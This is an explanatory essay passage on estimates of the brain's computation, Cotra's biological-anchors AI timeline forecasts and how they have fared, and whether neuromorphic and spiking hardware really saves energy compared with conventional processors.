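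In Carlsmith's personal judgement, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and there is a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is required. He consulted more than 30 experts but warns that the way he found them may have favoured people sympathetic to low figures. He also scaled up estimates for the retina, whose function is better understood than that of most brain tissue, to the whole brain. This gave 10¹² to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s using a simple account of what the retina does and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ using neural networks that predict its output, a range too wide to confirm or refute much.

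### Dendrites and the seven-layer network

Adding each weight directly to the membrane potential treats the cell as a point neuron, but real dendrites can produce spikes of their own. In one set of recordings that Carlsmith cites, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies.

In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues tried to find out how complicated a neuron with working dendrites is. They fed random spikes into the synapses of a detailed compartment model of one type of cortical neuron, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its response with millisecond precision. Only a network of seven layers, with 128 channels each, did this accurately. When they removed the effect of NMDA receptors, whose current depends on the local voltage, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

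Carlsmith calculated how much computation the larger network needs. For each simulated millisecond, the first layer performs 5.7 million multiply-add pairs (1,278 inputs × 35 time steps × 128 channels), and the other six layers perform 3.4 million. He rounds the total to 10 million pairs, or 2×10⁷ FLOP per millisecond, which is 2×10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron. A brain of 10¹¹ such neurons would need 2×10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times his central figure.

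Some of this total again comes from counting computation at every time step. The first layer processes every input at each step, although if each synapse receives one spike per second, only one or two of the 1,278 receive a spike in any given millisecond. Skipping the silent inputs would remove nearly all of the first layer's computation, but the other six layers would still need about 7×10²⁰ FLOP/s for a whole brain.

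A better reason to doubt the figure is that nobody has shown the network needs to be so large. Beniaguev and colleagues describe its size as an upper bound and say a much smaller network might do the same job. In an older study included in Carlsmith's survey, Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues explained 94% of the variation in another detailed model neuron's response with just two layers, and 82% with one.

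Predicting a neuron's behaviour is also different from performing its function. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but that does not mean a hurricane can do whatever a supercomputer can. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a living cortical neuron a task that their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence for the high estimates. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

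Dario Amodei, another of Carlsmith's advisers, offered a more general argument that dendrites cannot add much to the compute needed to model a neuron. If each dendritic branch sums its inputs and applies a non-linear function to the result, there cannot be more of these functions than inputs, because dendrites form a tree. Carlsmith gives the example of a neuron with 1,000 inputs, and counts 1 FLOP per addition and 10 per non-linear function. A point neuron then needs 1,010 FLOP, and a neuron with ten branches needs 1,120. With one function per input, the maximum, the total is still only about eleven times that of the point neuron.

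This argument assumes time-step counting, as Carlsmith acknowledges. With event counting, the same 1,000 inputs at one spike per second need only about one addition per millisecond, so the branches would account for most of the computation. Updating a hundred branches every millisecond would take 1,100 FLOP per millisecond. That is still slightly less than Izhikevich's count for a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, and it puts a whole brain at about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's range therefore covers a fair amount of dendritic computation, but not a seven-layer network in every cell. He says dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation firing decisions require.

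### Cotra's biological anchors

Carlsmith's figure is for running a finished system, and training one takes far more computation. His example is the image classifier ResNet-152, which uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify an image but took about 10¹⁹ to train. In a 2020 draft report, Cotra asked when a project could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

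Ajeya Cotra started from a brain figure close to Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and raised it about tenfold for an AI model, reasoning that human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. She then made six estimates of the computation needed to train the model, called biological anchors, and weighted each one. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists her medians, which assume 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight | Uses the human brain's FLOP/s? |
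|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | Yes |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% | Yes |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3×10³⁴ | 30% | Yes |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% | Yes |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | Yes |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | No |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all of these are much too low.

The lifetime anchor treats growing up as a training run. A person reaches the age of 32 after about 10⁹ seconds, which at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gives 10²⁴ FLOP. Taken literally, this estimate was too low, because Google's language model PaLM used 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP by 2022 and was not transformative. Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher, presumably in large part because she expected machines to learn much less efficiently than children.

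The neural network anchors assume a model that does about as much computation per second of experience as a brain and has the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) typical of a network of that kind. A model with more parameters needs more training data. If the estimate of the brain's computation were ten times higher, each piece of data would take ten times as much computation to process, and there would be more data. The total training computation would rise more than tenfold, and a hundredfold if data grew in proportion to parameters.

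These three anchors differ in their "effective horizon", which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This is about a second of reading for predicting the next word of a text, but it might be months for a skill such as running a research project. Cotra's horizons range from one second to 10⁹ seconds, which is nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten), compared with four for Carlsmith's range. She considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in her report.

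The genome anchor keeps the brain's FLOP/s but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. It assumes that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm, so it doesn't require an estimate for the human brain. The human spike count therefore affects anchors that together have 80% of the weight.

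To turn FLOP into dates, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, that better algorithms would halve the amount of computation required every two to three years, and that spending would grow until a training run cost 1% of the largest country's GDP. Her best guess was an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Other settings that she considered defensible moved the median to 2040 or 2090, according to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra described the numbers as "very much in flux".

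### Can a brain date anything?

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used a comparison with the brain to project human-level AI for about 2010. The Roadrunner supercomputer reached Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) begins with Moravec's forecast and argues that Cotra's has the same flaw. He thinks brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one uses is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He draws a parallel with energy, arguing that a brain runs on about 20 watts but nobody would have predicted human-level AI for the year when engineers could first supply a computer with that much power.

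Cotra's method avoids Moravec's particular mistake. In a full year at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Roadrunner would have performed about 3×10²² FLOP, far too little for any of her anchors. But it does so by adding assumptions about training, and Yudkowsky's objection applies to those too. He also expected researchers to find a quite different approach to AI before the brute-force one became affordable.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepts most of the specific weaknesses that critics have found. He argues in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, and later in a reply to Yudkowsky, that the anchors are useful for setting limits on when AI will arrive. He reasons that training one enormous model is a crude way to build AI, so if it would work by a certain year, AI should arrive by about that year, or earlier with a cleverer method.

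Using the anchors as an upper bound is reasonable but hard to test, because early arrival is compatible with any upper bound. It also leaves out the probabilities Cotra gave for early dates. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that she gave a 10% chance by 2031. Yudkowsky gave few numbers, but he offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

### How the forecast has fared

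Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022, partly because she now thought that automating AI research alone would be transformative. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes most of the original error to algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient per year, but the actual gain was about 200%. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, and she had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

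The retrospective relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to measure "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. It had grown 10.7-fold per year, compared with the 3.6-fold projected in Cotra's model and in Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of it. Over six years, the projected rate multiplies effective compute by about 2,200 and the actual rate by 1.5 million. When Crox put the new growth rates into Davidson's model, its median forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

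These rates also give a rough estimate for the largest models of 2026. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. Physical computation has grown 3.6-fold per year, which implies about 2×10²⁶ FLOP six years later, and better algorithms make that worth about 1.5×10²⁹ FLOP at 2020 efficiency. This extrapolated figure is above the median of the lifetime anchor and about 1/700 of the median of the short-horizon anchor. At the same pace, it would reach the short-horizon median in less than three more years.

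Growth this fast makes the forecast date depend much less on the spike count. A tenfold error in the brain figure shifts the dates from the lifetime and genome anchors by 1.8 years at the growth rate Cotra expected, but by about one year at the actual rate. At that rate, Carlsmith's whole range, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, corresponds to about four years. The shift could be up to twice as large for the neural network anchors, but even that is well below the roughly twenty years by which the original median now seems to be off.

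None of this shows that the brain was the right comparison. The anchors' medians range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, so some would have been close to almost any outcome. Human-level AI in Cotra's sense has also not arrived yet. Yudkowsky was right that her dates were too late, but the new approach he expected has not appeared. Astral Codex Ten attributes the progress since 2020 mostly to more computation, as Cotra had assumed.

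Evidence about the horizon is harder to interpret. Cotra's horizon is how much experience a model needs for each lesson during training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses "time horizon" for the length of task, in human expert time, that a finished model completes half the time. Astral Codex Ten argues that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out because models have already passed the range of seconds without becoming human-level, but this applies METR's measure to Cotra's anchor. A model that learned mainly by predicting the next word, with a training horizon of about a second, can complete tasks that take people hours. That seems to favour short training horizons over long ones, and Cotra gave them more weight in 2022.

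Cotra has since joined METR and has continued to underestimate progress. In January 2026 she predicted that the best model would reach a time horizon of about 24 hours on software tasks by the end of the year. The next month, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she raised her year-end estimate to more than 100 hours and gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026.

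Other forecasts have moved the same way. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that prediction markets and models based on computation now have central estimates in the 2030s. They also warn that influential models lack independent validation. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerns an earlier milestone, when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One of the project's forecasters moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the group's original model used METR's time horizons to set the computation required for that milestone, whereas Cotra had used the brain.

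## Energy claims for spiking networks and neuromorphic chips

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Many engineers infer that neuromorphic hardware (chips modelled on neural tissue) could use far less energy than ordinary processors by computing with sparse spikes. *Energy Aware Development of Neuromorphic Implantables* (2025) puts the saving at up to a factor of 100 for similar accuracy. Some chips save energy, mostly when they handle one input at a time. The advantage often shrinks or disappears when the ordinary processor works on many inputs together or uses low-precision numbers.

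### Energy per synaptic event

Dividing the brain's 20 watts by Carlsmith's 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second gives between 2 and 0.02 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) per event. These figures include the energy the brain uses for everything else, such as producing spikes and keeping its cells alive. *Efficient digital design of the nonlinear behavior of Hindmarsh–Rose neuron model* gives the nervous system's power as 10 to 20 watts, so the energy per event could be as little as half these figures.

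Electronic arithmetic already uses energy in this range. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) lists about 0.15 pJ for a 16-bit floating-point operation. Moving data takes much more energy. Sending one bit across a chip takes 0.6 pJ, and reading one bit from DRAM, the main memory outside the processor, takes about 5 pJ. Fetching a 16-bit weight from DRAM therefore takes about 80 pJ, more than 500 times the energy of the operation that uses it.

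Neuromorphic chips avoid most of that traffic but still use more energy per event than the brain. IBM reported 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt for its 2014 TrueNorth chip, or about 22 pJ per operation. Intel gave a minimum of 23.6 pJ per operation for its first Loihi chip, from 2018. It later combined 1,152 Loihi 2 chips into Hala Point, a system with about a billion neurons. Hala Point's stated peak of 380 trillion synaptic operations per second and maximum power of 2,600 watts imply about 7 pJ per operation. These figures are specifications, and a real task may use the hardware less efficiently.

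*Benchmarking Neuromorphic Hardware and Its Energy Expenditure* scaled the energy use of several systems up to a simulated brain whose neurons fire four times per second. The most efficient, an analogue chip that represents neurons with physical voltages and currents, would still need about 10,000 times as much energy as the brain. A newer manufacturing process might reduce that by a factor of 50. SpiNNaker, a machine that the University of Manchester built from many small digital processors, used about as much energy as ordinary CPUs and more than a GPU.

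### Additions instead of multiplications

Spiking hardware can save energy in three ways. First, an ordinary artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds the product to a running total, while a spiking neuron only needs to add the weight when a spike arrives. Second, the hardware can skip inputs that do not spike. Third, neuromorphic chips usually keep memory beside the processing units, so the weights travel only a short distance.

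The usual calculation covers only the first two. For a layer with N connections, it gives the energy per input as:

Ordinary layer: N × E(multiply-add)

Spiking layer: N × T × s × E(add)

A spiking layer uses less energy than an equivalent conventional layer when T × s, the average number of spikes per connection for each input, is below E(multiply-add) ÷ E(add), the ratio of the energy used by a multiply-add to that used by an add. T is the number of time steps the network spends on each input, and s is the probability of a spike at each step.

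The commonly used energy values are for chips made with 45-nanometre technology. The table in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015) gives 3.7 pJ for a 32-bit floating-point multiplication and 0.9 pJ for an addition, so a multiply-add takes 4.6 pJ, or 5.1 times as much as an addition. A conventional layer does one multiply-add per connection and a spiking layer does one addition per spike, so the spiking layer uses less energy if each connection carries fewer than about five spikes.

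*Attacking the Spike* (2022) uses these values to estimate energy savings of 1.78 to 12.61 times for spiking image classifiers. The network with the smallest saving performed almost three times as many operations as its ordinary counterpart, and it saved energy only because the calculation assigns so little energy to an addition. The paper calls its estimate pessimistic because it leaves out data movement and other features of neuromorphic chips, but including data movement often favours the ordinary network.

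### What memory does to the break-even point

The same 45-nanometre table lists 5 pJ for reading a 32-bit number from on-chip memory and 640 pJ for reading it from DRAM. If the hardware reads a weight from on-chip memory each time it uses one, a spike takes 5.9 pJ and an ordinary multiply-add takes 9.6 pJ, so the break-even point falls from 5.1 spikes to 1.6. If the weights are in DRAM, it falls to almost exactly one.

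Davidson and Furber (2021), in *Comparison of Artificial and Spiking Neural Networks on Digital Hardware*, made a similar calculation with data from the design of SpiNNaker2, the successor to SpiNNaker. They measured energy in units of one addition. For each connection, an ordinary input takes 12 units: five to read the neuron's state, five to multiply, one to add and one to write the state back. A spike takes seven because it needs no multiplication. Spiking therefore uses less energy below 12/7, or about 1.72, spikes per input. Elsewhere in the paper, they assume that writing takes about as much energy as reading, which would raise the totals to 16 and 11 and lower the limit to 1.45. Including a weight read for every connection lowers it further, to 1.3.

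*Are SNNs really more energy-efficient than ANNs?* (Dampfhoffer et al., 2022) puts the point at which spiking and ordinary networks use equal energy between 0.15 and 1.38 spikes per synapse, depending on how efficient the ordinary network's hardware is. That hardware can save energy by reading a weight once for many inputs and by skipping inputs that are zero. *All in one timestep* (2025) cites an estimate that synaptic operations account for 1% of the energy used by one spiking image classifier, so simplifying them would save little.

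The ordinary network can also use lower-precision numbers. Over T time steps, a spiking neuron can fire anywhere from 0 to T times, so its firing rate has T + 1 possible values. Five steps give six values, which fit in three bits. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared each spiking network with an ordinary network that had the same structure and sent numbers of matching precision. With five time steps, the spiking network used less energy only if its neurons fired in fewer than about 5.7% of the steps, or 0.29 spikes per input.

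Most of this result comes from communication. Each spike needs its own routing information, so Yan and colleagues assume that sending one to a neighbouring core takes 3 pJ, a figure based on the first Loihi. Sending numbers in a regular stream takes 0.25 pJ per bit, or 0.75 pJ for a three-bit number, so one spike takes as much energy to send as four such numbers. The model also includes the energy for reading and writing every neuron's state at every step, but this matters little when a neuron has thousands of inputs.

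Better communication hardware could change the result. Yan and colleagues tested 12 versions of an image classifier, using spike rates from the trained networks and energy estimates from their model. When sending a bit as a spike took 12 times as much energy as sending it in a stream, the spiking network used less energy in one version. It used less in 11 versions when a spike took four times as much energy, and in all 12 when the two methods took equal energy.

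Coding values in the timing of spikes, as in Maass's construction, also helps, because each neuron then needs at most one spike per input. Yan and colleagues estimated that the spiking network would use less energy with this code in seven of the 12 versions. *High-performance deep spiking neural networks with 0.3 spikes per neuron* reports that networks of this kind lost no accuracy in simulation.

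Other results vary, partly because the types of data differ. *An Analytical Estimation of Spiking Neural Networks Energy Efficiency* (Lemaire, Novac and colleagues, 2022) estimated that spiking networks were six to eight times more efficient than conventional ones on three types of data, including still images. But *Efficiency analysis of Artificial vs Spiking Neural Networks on FPGAs*, which measured image classifiers on reprogrammable chips, found the spiking versions clearly less efficient in general. *Benchmarking spiking neural networks across sensing modalities on edge devices* (2026) found that energy results depended on the type of data. Neuromorphic sensors produce data with long silent periods that a spiking network can skip, while ordinary video frames require dense computation and many memory reads. Lower energy use sometimes came with slower responses or higher memory use.

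### Measurements on Loihi 2

Three projects compared Loihi 2 with Nvidia's Jetson, a small computer with a GPU. *A Diagonal Structured State Space Model on Loihi 2* (2024) classified images presented as sequences of pixels. *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) removed noise from audio. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) ran a language model with 370 million parameters. The table gives energy in millijoules (mJ). A token is a word or part of a word.

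| Task | Loihi 2 | Jetson, one at a time | Jetson, many together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying an image | 1.8 | 23 | 0.22 or 0.96, depending on the dataset |
| Denoising one step of audio | 1.13 | 36.5 | 3.72, in groups of ten |
| Generating one token | 405 | 719 | Not tested |
| Reading one token of a prompt | 3.7 | Not tested | 4.4 |

Loihi 2 saved the most energy when the Jetson had to process each input as it arrived. A GPU can load a weight once and use it for a batch of inputs, which made the Jetson more efficient than Loihi 2 at classifying images. Batching doesn't help a device that must respond immediately. In the audio task, a step arrived every 8 ms, so collecting ten of them would introduce a delay. The audio figures combine measured power with a calculation for running at that rate.

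The language-model comparison is less even. The Jetson ran different models from Loihi 2, in 16-bit precision. One of them, Qwen2 with 500 million parameters, averaged 51.1% on six language tests, while a GPU simulation of the Loihi 2 model scored 39.8%. The energy figure for Loihi 2 excludes the layers that convert between tokens and the model's internal numbers, which would have needed about seven more chips.

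Abreu and colleagues first measured one of the model's 24 blocks on a single chip and estimated 59 mJ per generated token for the whole model. When they ran all the blocks on 24 chips, they measured 405 mJ, almost seven times as much. They attribute part of the slowdown to communication between chips, which they had left out of the estimate.

Idle chips also drew a lot of power. When the model generated text, only one of the 24 chips worked at any moment, because each token had to pass through all the blocks before the next could start. The system still drew about 17 watts, compared with 25 watts when it read a prompt and kept all the chips busy.

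The results do not isolate the benefit of spikes either, because the chips exchanged 16-bit numbers. The model's weights can take only three values, so it needs no matrix multiplications. The chips also store the weights locally.

*Efficient Reward-Based Structural Plasticity on a SpiNNaker 2 Prototype* (2019) measured some of these effects separately. A learning task used 450 microjoules with external DRAM, 356 with the data kept on the chip, and 171 when special circuits for exponentials and random numbers were also added. The circuits therefore saved more energy than the local memory did.

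### NorthPole and spiking language models

IBM's later NorthPole chip keeps memory beside its processing units, as TrueNorth did, but uses ordinary low-precision numbers instead of spikes. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes running a language model with 8 billion parameters on 84 NorthPole cards. The model used four-bit weights and averaged 56.8% on 19 benchmarks, compared with 56.4% for the original 16-bit version.

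The system generated 10,341 tokens per second for 28 users at once, and the cards and their servers drew 10 kilowatts. That is about 1 joule per token. Per parameter, it is roughly a ninth of the energy that Loihi 2 used to generate text. Serving many users explains part of the difference, because different cards can work on different users' tokens at the same time. DeBole and colleagues showed that a chip can run a useful language model with local memory and no spikes. They did not run the model on a GPU for comparison, so we can't tell from their results how much energy NorthPole saves.

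Language models that do use spikes have yet to show a similar result. Yan and colleagues estimated that a spiking version of Llama-2, with 7 billion parameters and 15 time steps, would use 3.8 times as much energy as a matching four-bit model. So many of its neurons are active that the most efficient method is to send a bit at every step, whether or not there is a spike. The spiking model then sends 15 bits for every four that the four-bit model sends, a ratio of 3.75. Using fewer steps saves energy but can reduce accuracy. When Yan and colleagues cut a smaller language model from three steps to one, its accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive fell from 90% to 67%.

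The energy comparison in *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026) counts only spikes, leaving out weight storage, communication between cores and the circuits that measure spike times. The paper acknowledges that the comparison does not establish an advantage over ordinary networks for a complete system.

### Synaptic operations and FLOP

A neuromorphic chip's synaptic operations per second per watt are not directly comparable with a GPU's FLOP/s per watt. A synaptic operation usually includes reading a weight and updating a neuron's state, while a FLOP is arithmetic alone. The figure for synaptic operations also depends on how busy the chip is. IBM reported 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt for TrueNorth on a typical network and 400 billion at very high spike rates, where more events shared the chip's fixed power use.

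The number of arithmetic operations that one synaptic operation stands for depends on the task. In the film-review test with 15 time steps, the spiking model's neurons fired in 30% of the steps, or about 4.6 times per input. Those 4.6 synaptic operations replaced one multiply-add, which is two arithmetic operations, so each was worth about 0.4 arithmetic operations. For a simulation of the brain, Carlsmith allows between 1 and 100 arithmetic operations (FLOP) per synaptic event.

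Some researchers have proposed common units for comparing spiking and ordinary networks. Shen and colleagues, in *Are Conventional SNNs Really Efficient?*, use a "bit budget" that covers the precision of weights and activations and the number of time steps. Narduzzi (2025) counts "effective" FLOP, which account for skipped operations in both kinds of network. Setting 80% of the weights to zero reduced this count by a factor of up to 8.9 in an ordinary recurrent network and 3.6 in a leaky integrate-and-fire network. Ordinary networks can therefore also benefit from skipping operations, sometimes more than spiking ones.

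### Is the brain near a physical limit?

Some writers on AI argue that the brain is close to the physical limits of energy efficiency. If they are right, computers will have little room to improve once they match the brain's efficiency. AI systems could keep getting more efficient long after that point if the brain is far from those limits.

The best-known limit, Landauer's limit, is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3×10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses 0.02 to 2 pJ per synaptic event, roughly 7 million to 700 million times as much.

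The argument that the brain's energy use is nearly optimal is that a synapse does far more than erase a bit. If a signal consists of N charged particles, random variation limits its precision to about ½ log₂ N bits, so eight bits require 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, particles. At 0.1 electronvolts each, one synaptic operation uses about 10⁻¹⁵ joules, and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second use 0.1 to 1 watt. Sending signals along the brain's wiring adds about 1 watt, assuming 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre. On these figures, the brain uses only 10 to 20 times the minimum power.

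Both parts of the estimate are uncertain. The synaptic energy would be 64 times lower with 5 bits per synapse, the figure Carlsmith cites. Wiring can also use less energy than the estimate assumes. A 10-gigabit Ethernet link over 100 metres of copper uses 2 to 5 watts at each end, which is 10 to 25 times less energy per bit per nanometre. But copper cables are much thicker than axons, so the brain might not be able to match this.

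Even if each synaptic operation uses close to the minimum energy, a different algorithm might need far fewer operations for the same task. Critics also doubt that energy will be the limiting factor for AI. A system drawing 1 kilowatt, 50 times the brain's power, would use about $880 of electricity per year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is far less than most salaries in rich countries, though the hardware would cost extra.
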